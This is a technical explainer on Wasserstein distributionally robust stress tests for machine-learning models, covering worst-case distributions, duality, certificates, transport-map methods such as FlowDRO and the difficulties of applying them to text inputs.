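# Worst-case distribution stress tests for models that take text as input

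## What is a worst-case distribution, and why test a model against one?

A distributionally robust stress test measures how badly a machine-learning model can perform when the mix of inputs it meets in use differs from the mix its developers tested it on. The tester sets a limit on how far the distribution of inputs may drift, searches within that limit for the distribution on which the model does worst, called the worst-case distribution, and records the model's average loss there. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (Monteiro and Loubes, 2026) traces stress tests to finance, where regulators ask what a specific economic shock would do. A more systematic version picks the distribution that maximises a portfolio's loss, subject to a limit on how implausible that distribution may be. Researchers have since applied the method to tabular data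 and images. Most of the mathematics behind it concerns inputs that vary continuously, such as the brightness of a pixel. Text does not vary continuously, so it is unclear how much of the method carries over.

### Expected loss under two distributions

A loss function ℓ assigns each input x a number that measures how wrong the model is on it. The simplest loss for a classifier is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected loss, written $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(X)]$, is the average loss over inputs drawn from a distribution P. With the 0-or-1 loss, this is the error rate.

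The nominal distribution P is the one the test data come from. A shifted distribution Q is any other distribution the model's data might come from. The distinction is older than machine learning. *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) illustrates it with a shopkeeper who must order stock before knowing the demand. If running short costs three times as much per item as overstocking, the best order is the 75th percentile of demand. A shopkeeper who takes that percentile from last year's sales will order too little if demand has since gone up, even if she calculates it correctly.

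A test score estimates the expected loss under P. With 10,000 test items and an error rate of 5%, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points. More items from P would shrink the standard error, but not the gap between P and Q. Suppose a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another and, to use invented figures, errs on 20% of the pairs containing a negation such as "not" and on 2% of the rest. If 10% of the pairs under P contain a negation, its error rate is 3.8%. If 60% do under Q and everything else stays the same, the rate is 12.8%, and it could be much higher if the negated pairs in Q are also harder. This weakness is realistic. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how negation words and contradiction go together in MultiNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, so a model can score well there by relying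 on the negation words.

So a score under P alone puts no bound on the loss under Q. Q might have nothing in common with P, and Yu and colleagues point out that no model can generalise to data that bear no resemblance to its training data. To say anything useful about Q, we must first limit how far it can be from P, which requires a distance between distributions.

### Couplings, ground cost and the Wasserstein distance

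The distance in most common use for this purpose treats a distribution as a heap of earth. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe it as the least cost of turning one pile of dirt into another. Two ingredients make the picture exact. The ground cost c(x, y) is the price of moving one unit of probability from x to y, or in other words of changing input x into input y. A coupling π is a complete plan for the move: a joint distribution over pairs (x, y) whose first members follow P and whose second members follow Q. It fixes how much probability goes from each starting point to each destination. Every coupling has an average cost, and the Wasserstein distance comes from the cheapest one:

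$$W(P,Q) = \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\,[c(x,y)].$$

If c is an ordinary distance, this minimum is the order-1 Wasserstein distance. If c is the squared distance, the square root of the minimum is the order-2 distance, which most of the recent work uses.

Suppose, for example, that we describe each message that reaches a classifier only by its number of misspelt words. Under P, half the messages have no misspellings and half have three. Under Q, half have one and half have four. The ground cost is the difference in the number of misspellings. One coupling adds one misspelling to every message, so its average ground cost is 1. Another changes the messages with no misspellings to have four, and those with three to have one. These changes have ground costs of 4 and 2, so the average is 3. No coupling has a lower average than the first, so the order-1 distance between P and Q is 1.

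On a line, we can check this more quickly by taking the absolute difference between the shares of P and Q that lie at or below each position, then adding up these differences. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to survey answers on a scale from 1 to 10. Here the shares differ by one half at positions 0 and 3 and are equal at every other position, so the sum is again 1.

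### The ball and the worst case inside it

All distributions within Wasserstein distance δ of P form the Wasserstein ball of radius δ around P. The stress test consists of finding the highest expected loss in that ball:

$$\max_{Q\,:\,W(P,Q)\le\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(X)].$$

A Q that attains the maximum is a worst-case distribution. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is the wider field in which one chooses a model to make this maximum small. A stress test leaves the model as it is and solves only the maximisation. (Searching over all distributions sounds hopeless, but a duality argument reduces it to a search over single inputs.)

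If the classifier in the misspelling example answers correctly with up to three misspellings and fails with four or more, its error rate under P is zero. A radius of 0.3 in the order-1 distance allows an average change of 0.3 misspellings per message. The smallest change that causes an error is adding one misspelling to a message that already has three. The radius allows this for 30% of all messages, so the worst-case error rate is 30%. At radius 1, adding one misspelling to every message that has three, which is half of all messages, uses 0.5 of the radius. The remaining 0.5 allows four misspellings to be added to clean messages making up a further eighth of the total, which raises the worst-case error rate to 62.5%.

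This answer depends on the ground cost as much as on the radius. If the ground cost is the squared number of added misspellings, ruining a clean message has a ground cost of 16 rather than 4, and the error rate at radius 1 reaches only about 53%.

A simple bound limits how much harm a given radius can do. Kuhn and colleagues show that the expected losses under two distributions differ by at most the order-1 distance between them times the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which is the most the loss can change per unit of distance. In the example, the loss rises by at most 1 per misspelling, so the bound at radius 0.3 is 30%, which equals the true worst case. At radius 1, the bound is 100%, well above the true worst case of 62.5%. For a large neural network, the constant is hard to find and may be enormous, which is one reason to search for the worst case instead of relying on the bound.

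A limit on the Wasserstein distance allows Q to contain inputs that never occur under P, as long as they are close to inputs that do. The worst case above requires this, because its messages with four misspellings never occur under P. Relative entropy, the measure of implausibility in the finance version, is infinite for any Q that puts probability where P has none, so a limit on it allows Q to change the probabilities of existing inputs but not to add new ones.

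That freedom creates a problem, because counting errors on changed inputs requires knowing their correct labels. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) handles this by treating images with different labels as infinitely far apart, so that every altered picture of a cat still counts as a cat. Assuming that labels stay the same is safe for faint changes to pixels but much less safe for a sentence, where inserting "not" may reverse the correct answer. Monteiro and Loubes do not make this assumption. They shift a data set to the nearest one with, say, a higher average age, and they track the model's predictions instead of its accuracy because they have no true labels for the shifted records.

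### Three ways to test under shift

The oldest and simplest approach is a fixed benchmark of shifted data. Someone collects or builds a second data set that differs from the first in a known respect and runs the model on it. One of the text benchmarks that Yu and colleagues list is CivilComments, a set of online comments that a classifier marks as toxic or not, in which toxicity is correlated with mentions of gender or race. The inputs are real and people have labelled them, which is not possible with either of the other approaches. But the result holds only for one Q, or a handful, chosen in advance. Most of the image benchmarks in the survey cover a single kind of shift, and a model that scores well on one of them may still score badly under a shift that nobody thought to collect data for.

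A second approach changes each test input separately, as harmfully as possible within a limit δ that applies to every input alike. The quantity of interest is

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\max_{x'\,:\,c(x,x')\le\delta}\ell(x')\Big].$$

This is the usual meaning of an adversarial attack. In text, the changes are often word substitutions, and the number of combinations grows very quickly because each word can change independently of the others. The 2019 paper *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* reports a median of $10^{31}$ permitted variants per film review in the IMDB collection.

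A worst-case distribution differs from this in where the limit applies. The radius of the ball caps the average change over all inputs, so some inputs may change a great deal and others not at all. In the misspelling example, a limit of 0.3 per message allows no changes, because misspellings come in whole numbers, and the error rate stays at zero. With an average of 0.3, the error rate is 30%. With a limit of 1 per message, the messages that already have three misspellings fail and the clean ones don't, so the error rate is 50%, compared with 62.5% for an average of 1. Bai and colleagues describe the general relation between the two tests. As the order of the Wasserstein distance rises, the largest changes carry more weight, and at order infinity the ball caps every individual change, which is the per-input test. At any finite order, the average limit gives a strictly stronger test at the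 same radius, because an input near the model's decision boundary needs only a small change, and the rest of its allowance can go to inputs further away.

The difference is large in practice, at least for images. Bai and colleagues tested leading networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers that resist attack, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When every pixel of every image could change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, a standard set of per-image attacks reduced average accuracy to 57.66%. When 8/255 was instead the limit on the root-mean-square change over all images (measuring each image by its most altered pixel), accuracy fell to 45.46%. A follow-up paper from the same group, *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025), reports results for single networks. One network's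 accuracy was 92.44% on clean images, 70.62% under the per-image limit and 52.14% under the average limit. Further training against the average-limit attack raised the last figure to 55.93% but lowered the per-image figure to 69.19%, so a model can improve on one test while getting worse on the other.

In the 2023 experiments, the average-budget attack lowered accuracy to 45.46% only when it used a loss function that is flat on images the network already gets wrong. With a loss function common in per-image attacks, the search wasted budget on those images and accuracy was 79.00%, which made the stronger test look like the easier one. Any search of this kind finds a bad distribution in the ball, but not necessarily the worst one, so its result is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. An upper bound requires a proof, and a proved bound is called a certificate.

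An average budget can also make the test less realistic. In the radius-1 example, a quarter of the clean messages went from no misspellings to four, although messages gained only one on average. Whether this realistically represents what users might do depends on the ground cost and the radius, neither of which can be derived from the mathematics.

### Tokens, and the difficulty with text

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. An input is then a sequence of tokens. *SOL* (2026), a paper on distances between collections of text, defines the set of possible inputs as all sequences up to some maximum length. This set is finite but very large. For example, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens. Token sequences are discrete, so one cannot change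 gradually into another the way an image can gradually darken. They also differ in length, so a text is not a point with a fixed number of coordinates. *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason even a basic statistic such as a covariance does not apply to texts directly.

The newest constructions of worst-case distributions do not work for token sequences. In *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025) take P to be a distribution over vectors of real numbers and require it to have a density, which means roughly that no single point has positive probability. With a density, a theorem of Brenier's lets them produce the worst case by moving each input to exactly one new place. A distribution over token sequences has no density, because each text that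 can occur has positive probability, and a worst case may need to split that probability between destinations. In the example at radius 0.3, three fifths of the probability at three misspellings moved to four and two fifths stayed where it was, which no rule with a single destination per input can produce. *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift* (2026) defines the ball without requiring a density for either distribution, and the maximisation still makes sense for text once there is a ground cost between texts. Only the method for generating the worst case depends on the density, and Cheng and colleagues tested theirs only on simulated points and images.

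## How is the worst-case distribution in a Wasserstein ball found, and what does it guarantee?

A duality argument adds a penalty for moving probability, which turns the search over a Wasserstein ball into a small, separate search for each test input. The same calculation gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

### From a search over distributions to a search over inputs

Any Q in the ball has a coupling with P whose average ground cost is at most δ. This coupling defines a transport kernel, a rule that sends each input x to one or more destinations z with fixed probabilities. For a sample of N test inputs, *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) writes the kernel as N separate distributions, one per input. Choosing Q then means choosing these N distributions. The only constraint they share is the budget δ,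 so moving one input further leaves less of it for the others.

Now charge a transport price λ ≥ 0 for each unit of ground cost. For every kernel that stays within the budget,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(z)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(z)]+\lambda\big(\delta-\mathbb{E}[c(x,z)]\big)\ =\ \lambda\delta+\mathbb{E}[\ell(z)-\lambda c(x,z)].$$

The inequality holds because the added term is never negative within the budget. On the right-hand side, the inputs no longer compete for anything. The best destination for x is whichever z maximises ℓ(z) − λc(x,z), whatever happens to the other inputs. Spreading x over several destinations only averages such values, and an average cannot exceed the best of them. So for any λ, the worst-case loss is at most λδ plus the average over P of these separate maxima. Strong duality is the result that, at the best λ, this bound is exact:

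$$\max_{Q\,:\,W(P,Q)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(X)]\ =\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\delta+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_z\big(\ell(z)-\lambda c(x,z)\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The bound is tight because the average distance moved can be made equal to δ at some λ. When λ is near zero, the best destinations are far away and the average distance exceeds δ. As λ increases, the best destinations get closer and the average falls. When it equals δ, the added term is zero and both steps of the argument become equalities. Sometimes the average jumps from above δ to below it at a single value of λ. At that value, some input has two equally good destinations, and splitting its probability between them makes the average exactly δ.

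The misspelling example has such a split. Half the messages have three misspellings, half have none, and the classifier fails at four. Pushing a message from three to four raises the loss by 1 at a ground cost of 1, which is worthwhile if λ is below 1. Pushing a clean message to four raises the loss by the same amount at a cost of 4, which is worthwhile only if λ is below 1/4. The quantity to minimise is

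$$\lambda\delta+\tfrac12\max(0,\,1-\lambda)+\tfrac12\max(0,\,1-4\lambda).$$

At radius 0.3 the minimum is 0.3, at λ = 1. For that λ, moving a message with three misspellings gives the same value as leaving it in place, which is why the worst case moves only some of them. At radius 1 the minimum is 0.625, at λ = 1/4. Both minima agree with the direct calculation. The minimizing λ is also the rate at which the worst-case error rate grows with the radius. Increasing the radius by 0.01 adds one percentage point to the error rate near radius 0.3 and a quarter of a point near radius 1.

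Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, prove strong duality under very weak conditions. The inputs can come from any Polish space, which is a set with a distance that makes it complete (a sequence has a limit in the set if its points get arbitrarily close to one another) and separable (some countable list of points comes arbitrarily close to every point). The ground cost must be non-negative, zero only when nothing moves, and lower semicontinuous, so it never jumps upwards at a limit, but it need not be symmetric. The loss must have a finite average under P and be upper semicontinuous, so for a 0-or-1 loss, inputs on the edge of the error region must count as errors.

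Gao and Kleywegt (2016) published a very similar theorem a few days later in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, for ground costs that are a distance raised to a power of at least 1. Blanchet and Murthy object that its proof seems to assume, without stating it, that the space is locally compact. This assumption matters for random paths in continuous time, which are Blanchet and Murthy's main application, but not for images or tables. Neither theorem requires P to have a density.

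Gao and Kleywegt show that if P is a sample of N equally weighted points and a worst-case distribution exists, then there is one with at most N + 1 points. In that distribution, each data point's full weight goes to a single destination, except that one point's weight may be split between two.

### A worked example with a normal distribution

Let P be the standard normal distribution, with loss v² and the squared distance as the ground cost. If the order-2 Wasserstein distance is at most δ, the average squared move is at most δ², so the first term of the dual is λδ² instead of λδ.

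At price λ, a point x moves to the z that maximises z² − λ(z − x)². If λ is 1 or less, there is no maximum (except at x = 0 when λ is exactly 1), because the penalty cannot keep up with the loss and z runs off to infinity. If λ is greater than 1, setting the derivative 2z − 2λ(z − x) to zero gives z = λx/(λ − 1), where the penalised loss is λx²/(λ − 1). Since x² averages 1 under P, the dual value is

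$$\lambda\delta^2+\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-1}.$$

Its derivative, δ² − 1/(λ − 1)², is zero at λ = 1 + 1/δ. Substituting this value back gives z = (1 + δ)x and a loss of (1 + δ)². The worst case therefore stretches every point away from zero by a factor of 1 + δ, which gives a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 + δ. The average squared move is δ², the most the ball allows. At δ = 0.5, the minimizing λ is 3, every point ends up 1.5 times as far from zero, and the loss rises from 1 to 2.25.

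| Price λ | Stretch factor | Radius at which this price is best | Dual value at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 3.85 |

With a per-input limit of 0.5, every point would move outwards by 0.5 and the loss would be only about 2.05, because points in the tails could not move further in exchange for points near zero moving less.

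Feng and Schlögl (2019), in *Model Risk Measurement under Wasserstein Distance*, reach the same result for the variance of an asset's return. Without an extra constraint to spread the distribution out, their worst-case variance is the nominal variance divided by (1 − 1/λ)², which is 2.25 times the nominal value at λ = 3. They also argue that the worst case never has to split a point's probability between destinations, since an adversary gains nothing by moving some of it to a second-best destination. This holds here because each point has only one best destination, but it fails when two destinations tie, as in the misspelling example.

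### Extremal distributions, and a case with no worst case

Duality gives the worst-case loss but not the distribution that produces it. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn argue that a meaningful stress test requires knowing which distributions in the ball are extreme, and they give a way to construct them. They assume that P is a sample, that the distance is of order 1, that the possible inputs form a closed convex set, and that the loss is the largest of K concave functions. This form includes piecewise linear losses and the 0-or-1 loss for a system that is safe inside a region with flat faces and unsafe outside it.

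Under these assumptions, each data point splits into at most K pieces, one for each concave function. The unknowns are the share of probability in each piece and that share multiplied by the distance the piece moves. The problem is convex in these unknowns, so standard software finds the global optimum. The result is a finite list of inputs with probabilities, which a tester can read through. The inputs are generally new ones near the data. A neural network's loss is not usually the maximum of a manageable number of concave functions, so this method rarely applies directly to neural networks.

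Sometimes no worst-case distribution exists. In an example from the same paper, P puts all its probability at 0, the loss at a point v is the larger of 0 and v − 1, and the ground cost is the distance moved. Moving a fraction 1/k of the probability to the point kδ uses exactly the budget δ and, once kδ is greater than 1, produces an expected loss of δ − 1/k. This approaches δ as k grows. No distribution in the ball reaches δ, because the loss at any point other than 0 is strictly less than the distance from 0, and the average distance is at most δ. As k grows, the inputs that produce the loss become rarer and more extreme, and the sequence doesn't converge to a worst-case distribution that a tester could write down.

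With a loss of v² and the same ground cost, the worst-case loss is infinite at every radius above zero, because moving a fraction δ/ρ of the probability to a distant point ρ produces a loss of δρ, which grows without limit as ρ increases. To prevent this, the ground cost has to grow at least as fast as the loss, which is why the normal example uses squared distance. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that, under their assumptions, a worst-case distribution exists if the inputs lie in a closed and bounded set, as pixel values do, or if the loss is concave.

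### Certificates for neural networks

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, fix the price λ instead of the radius. They train a network to make the average of the penalised maxima small, alternating gradient steps on the inputs with gradient steps on the network's weights. Adding λ times the budget to that average gives a certificate, since the upper bound in the duality argument holds for any λ and for every radius at once. (Extending it from the test sample to P itself takes an allowance for sampling error.)

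The certificate depends on finding the true maximum for each input, and a high enough λ guarantees that gradient ascent can find it. Suppose the ground cost is squared distance and the gradient of the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then the loss curves upwards by at most L in any direction, while the penalty curves by 2λ. If 2λ is greater than L, the penalised loss has a single peak, and gradient ascent reaches it from any starting point. In the normal example L is 2, which again puts the threshold at λ = 1. Below the threshold, the penalised loss of a network can have many peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at a low one.

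A large λ permits only small moves, which can make the bound loose at larger radii. In the table above, a λ of 11 gives the exact worst case at radius 0.1 but a bound of 3.85 at radius 0.5, where the true value is 2.25. For a deep network, L is hard to determine and may be very large. If the network uses ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged), its gradient jumps at the kinks and L is generally not finite. Without a proved L, a tester who sets λ by trial and error has only an estimate of the bound, not a certificate.

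### Three claims that "guaranteed" can mean

Papers on this subject use the language of guarantees for at least three different claims.

Any search of the ball gives one guarantee, a lower bound: the worst case is at least as bad as the distribution the search found. The tester does not need the exact Wasserstein distance, because the average cost of the moves made can only overstate it. In the normal example at δ = 0.5, shifting every point by 0.5 in the same direction shows that the worst case is at least 1.25, and pushing every point outwards by 0.5 raises this bound to about 2.05. A weak search still gives a true lower bound, but a less informative one.

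Another claim is that no distribution in the ball has a higher expected loss than a stated value. This requires a dual value computed with the global inner maximum for every input. The multiplier λ need not be optimal. Even λ = 2 gives a valid upper bound of 2.5, so a tester who didn't know the worst case could still report that it lies between 2.05 and 2.5. But if the search misses the global maximum, the reported bound can be false. In the misspelling example at radius 1, the true worst case is 62.5%, and the correct dual value at λ = 0.2 is 70%. Suppose the inner search adds one misspelling at a time and stops as soon as the penalised loss falls. On clean messages it stops after the first misspelling, because the loss only rises at the fourth. It then returns a dual value of 60%, which is below the true worst case.

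The upper bound over the ball is guaranteed to hold in deployment only if the ball contains the distribution the model will meet there. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that, if the distribution that generated the sample has light enough tails, then for any chosen probability below 1 there is a radius at which the ball around the sample contains that distribution with at least that probability. This radius shrinks as the sample grows. When the ball does contain the distribution, the dual value bounds the expected loss on new data from the same source. The theorem covers only sampling error, and does not limit how far the source can change after the test.

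The choice of distance matters for this third claim as well. Gao and Kleywegt compare the grey-level histogram of a photograph that has lost some contrast with the histograms of the true image and of an image too dark to make out. The relative entropy is 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one, so any relative-entropy ball large enough to contain the true image's histogram also contains the dark one's. The order-1 Wasserstein distances are 30.7 and 84.0, so a Wasserstein ball can contain the true image's histogram without containing the dark one's.

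### The smallest shift that does a given amount of harm

Because the right radius is hard to know, a tester can instead fix a loss and find the smallest shift that produces it. In the normal example, a loss of r requires a radius of √r − 1, so if a loss of 4 counts as failure, the model fails at radius 1. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses this smallest shift to measure a model's stability. The tester no longer has to choose a radius, and people usually find it easier to agree on an acceptable loss than on a distance between distributions.

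Their measure of a shift includes reweighting as well as transport. Each data point has a weight, which starts at 1, and the weights must average 1. Moving a point adds θ₁ per unit of squared distance to the size of the shift, and changing the weights adds θ₂ per unit of a divergence such as relative entropy. Changing a label makes the shift infinitely large. If θ₂ is infinite, points can only move, which gives the Wasserstein problem, and if θ₁ is infinite, they can only be reweighted. The dual again has one inner maximisation per data point. With the 0-or-1 loss, the inner maximum is the larger of h − θ₁d* and zero, where h is the multiplier on the loss and d* is the point's distance to the nearest input the model gets wrong.

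In their main comparison, Blanchet and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict whether a Californian earns more than $50,000, using 2,000 census records for training and 2,000 for evaluation. They then looked for the smallest shift that would raise the cross-entropy loss to 3.0. This shift was larger for networks trained with the penalised objective of Sinha and colleagues, or with a method that emphasises high-loss records, than for ordinary networks. The first kind was more stable when moving data points added little to the measured size of the shift, and the second when reweighting them added little. The same pattern appeared in data on public health insurance and on 6,882 Brazilian COVID-19 patients. As in the image experiments of Bai and colleagues, robustness to one kind of shift did not carry over fully to another.

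The criterion can also be restricted to a single feature. Blanchet and colleagues asked how small a shift in one feature would bring the error rate to 40%. For income prediction, a neural network and a logistic regression were notably sensitive to the feature recording whether a person is American Indian. The network's accuracy was 82% overall but 72% for the racial group it served worst. Adversarial training on that one feature improved the worst group's accuracy more than adversarial training on all the racial features did.

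For neural networks, these numbers come from gradient ascent, so they are not certificates. If the search misses the worst destinations, it overstates the shift required and makes the model look more stable than it is. Part of the difference between two models under this criterion may therefore reflect how easily the search finds each model's worst destinations.

### A test bench for black-box models

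The stress test of Monteiro and Loubes also looks for the smallest shift in order-2 Wasserstein distance that meets a condition, but the condition is on the average of a feature rather than on the loss. Duality again reduces this to one small problem per record. When the condition concerns the average of a single feature, every record shifts by the same amount. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of records, and the tester needs only the model's predictions.

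To compare features with different units, Monteiro and Loubes set the stress with a parameter τ that runs from −1 to 1 in 21 steps. At τ = −1 the feature's average falls to its original 5th percentile, at 0 nothing changes, and at 1 the average rises to its original 95th percentile. They tested four standard classifiers, including gradient boosting and naive Bayes, on the Adult Income data, which has 48,842 records and 37 features. They also tested a convolutional network with 390,410 parameters and 91% test accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, which has 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. For the images, they stressed average brightness.

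Brightening the pictures changed almost 20% of the network's predictions, while darkening them had little effect. In the income data, stressing age or years of education changed nearly 10% of predictions. The share of people predicted to have a high income rose with average age up to about 50. Raising the average capital gain brought the rates of favourable predictions for women and men closer together, although the classifier did not change. Someone who chose the test data for an audit could use such a shift to make a biased model look fair.

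Monteiro and Loubes describe their shifts as worst-case or most influential, but the procedure does not use the model to choose them. The tester chooses the direction of the change, and the method finds the smallest shift that produces it. The 20% figure is therefore best read as a lower bound on how many predictions a shift of that size can change. A search that used the model to choose the shift might find one that changes far more. The shifts are also not small at the most extreme settings, where the average record has a value that only one in twenty had before.

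Monteiro and Loubes also limited the bench to classifiers that are insensitive to the scale of the features, because adding a constant to every record would compromise the analysis of a model whose inputs must first be standardised. They have not tried the method on text, which has no obvious counterpart to adding a constant, but they propose applying it in a learned embedding space.

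## How does a transport map generate worst-case inputs?

Most of the searches described so far change only the inputs in a test sample, so a tester who collects another thousand inputs has to run another thousand searches. A transport map is a function T that sends each input x to exactly one changed input T(x). It can turn a fresh draw from P into a draw from the shifted distribution Q without another search. In their 2026 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues use the example of a uniform rise in demand, where T adds the same amount to every past demand figure and the resulting figures follow the new distribution. In worst-case generation, the model's loss determines where T sends each input.

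### Brenier's theorem

Unlike a coupling between P and Q, a map cannot split the probability at one point between several destinations. For example, if P has all its probability at 0, and Q has half at −1 and half at 1, no map turns P into Q. Brenier's theorem gives conditions under which the optimal coupling, the one with the lowest average ground cost, is a map. Suppose the inputs are vectors of real numbers, the ground cost is squared distance, and the average squared length of a vector is finite under both P and Q. If P also has a density (Q does not need one), the optimal coupling sends almost every x to a single destination. The resulting map is the only optimal one, apart from differences on sets of inputs with probability zero under P.

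In one dimension, the optimal transport map sends each percentile of P to the same percentile of Q, so the median of P goes to the median of Q. In the earlier normal-distribution example, this map is T(x) = (1 + δ)x.

The theorem lets a tester search over functions instead of distributions. Take the penalised problem, in which Q can be any distribution with a finite average squared length but pays for its distance from P:

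$$\max_Q\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(X)]-\frac{1}{2\gamma}W_2(P,Q)^2.$$

Here W₂ is the order-2 Wasserstein distance, and γ is another way of writing the transport price, λ = 1/(2γ). A larger γ makes movement cheaper. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that if P has a density, this problem has the same maximum as

$$\max_T\ \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\ell(T(x))-\frac{1}{2\gamma}|T(x)-x|^2\Big].$$

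The proof has two parts. First, any map T produces a distribution Q, and sending each x to T(x) is one coupling of P and Q. The average squared distance under this coupling is at least the minimum over all couplings, which is the squared Wasserstein distance, so T's value in the second problem is at most Q's value in the first. Second, for any Q, Brenier's theorem provides a map from P to Q whose average squared distance equals the squared Wasserstein distance, so that map's value equals Q's. Only the second part requires P to have a density.

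As in the duality argument, the objective separates into one problem per input: T(x) is the v that maximises ℓ(v) − |v − x|²/(2γ). If the loss is smooth, setting the gradient to zero gives

$$T(x)=x+\gamma\,\nabla\ell(T(x)),$$

so each input moves by γ times the gradient of the loss at its destination. For a finite sample, Xu and colleagues show that searching for T is the same as solving these problems separately for each data point. Switching to maps therefore doesn't uncover a worse distribution on the sample itself. The gain is that a tester can approximate T with a neural network and apply it to inputs outside the sample.

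### FlowDRO

Xu and colleagues raised two objections to earlier methods that found the worst-case distribution around a sample by solving a linear program. First, the number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of data points, so the roughly 5,000 images per digit in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, would lead to about 25 million unknowns. Second, the solution covers only the data points, so a detector built from it has no defined output for any other test input.

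The FlowDRO method represents the transport map T as a flow. A neural network assigns a velocity to every position and time, and T(x) is the point reached by starting at x and following these velocities for one unit of time. Training adjusts the network to maximise the average penalised objective over the sample. A second flow can turn random noise into draws from P, and applying T to these draws gives unlimited new inputs from the worst-case distribution.

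Long flows are hard to train, so Xu and colleagues train several short ones, called blocks, in sequence. Each block starts from the positions where the previous one left the points, and its penalty counts distance only from there. This changes the problem slightly, so a stack of blocks need not solve the penalised problem for the γ the tester intended. With loss v², for example, one block with γ = 0.25 doubles every number, but two blocks with γ = 0.125 each multiply it by 4/3, for a total of about 1.78. The tester can still measure how far the points moved and what loss they reached.

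In the main image experiment, FlowDRO attacked VGG-16, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The map moved each image's latent code, a vector of 192 numbers, rather than its pixels. A variational autoencoder, which is a pair of networks, compressed the images into these codes and turned the moved codes back into images. The classifier's accuracy fell from 87.02% on clean test images to 24.22% on the moved ones. Xu and colleagues compared this with projected gradient descent (PGD), which attacks each image separately by repeatedly following the gradient of the loss within a fixed limit. With the same average squared change, PGD lowered accuracy to 61.44% when the limit applied to the total change in an image, and to 41.57% when it applied to the largest change in any pixel.

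An attack with an average limit should do more harm than one with a per-image limit of the same size, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Undefended image classifiers often lose nearly all their accuracy to per-image gradient attacks, so 61.44% may mean that the baseline was weak. Compressing and rebuilding an image also alters it, which may cause some errors even if the map does nothing.

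The labels raise a more serious doubt. Xu and colleagues see it as an advantage that FlowDRO changes the content of images, while PGD adds something closer to noise. In one of their MNIST experiments, the map turned a 0 into an 8. If the new image does show an 8, a classifier that classifies it as an 8 is right, but the test counts this as an error because the label is still 0. The accuracy of 24.22% may therefore understate how well the classifier performs.

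Xu and colleagues also used the map for training, alternating between several updates to T and one update to the classifier. They attacked the resulting classifiers with PGD and compared them with classifiers trained using Sinha and colleagues' method. The classifiers trained with the map did slightly better in all but one case when attacks were smaller than about a fifth of the size of the image, and they made clearly fewer errors when attacks were larger. The labels are less of a concern here, at least for weak attacks, because the test images came from PGD rather than the learned map.

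### From experiments to convergence proofs

Methods that learn the worst-case distribution with a neural network had no proof that their training converges. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Iterative Algorithms in Continuous Probability Spaces* (Zhu and Xie, 2024) proves convergence for a different scheme, which alternates between updating the model and updating the distribution. The distribution update is a modified Jordan-Kinderlehrer-Otto step, which chooses the next distribution by trading off improvement in the objective against distance from the current distribution.

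Zhu and Xie bound the number of updates needed to reach an approximate stationary point, where the gradients are close to zero. Their distribution updates can be inexact, and they expect the results to extend to losses that are neither convex nor smooth. But they show that the worst-case distribution can be computed efficiently only when the regularisation parameter, which is linked to the radius of the ball, is large enough.

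In their 2025 paper on worst-case generation, Cheng and colleagues worked with the transport map itself to avoid two limitations of nested methods, such as that of Sinha and colleagues. Nested methods solve the inner problem for every data point before each update to the model. The inner problem may be hard to solve at a large γ, and the solutions apply only to the training points. The algorithm from Cheng and colleagues instead takes one small step on each part of the problem at a time, and trains a network alongside to extend the map to new inputs.

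### The 2025 algorithm, step by step

The algorithm starts with a sample of data points x₁, …, xₙ and a model with weights θ. It places one particle vᵢ at each data point, to represent the current guess at T(xᵢ). It also starts a transport network, which at first leaves every input where it is. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a batch of data points.
2. Move each particle in the batch a small step uphill on its own penalised loss, with step size η:

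$$v_i\ \leftarrow\ v_i+\eta\Big(\nabla_v\ell(\theta,v_i)-\frac{1}{\gamma}(v_i-x_i)\Big).$$

3. Change the weights θ a small step in the direction that lowers the model's average loss, using the positions the particles had before step 2.
4. Adjust the transport network so that its output for each xᵢ in the batch is closer to the new vᵢ, by reducing the average squared distance between them.

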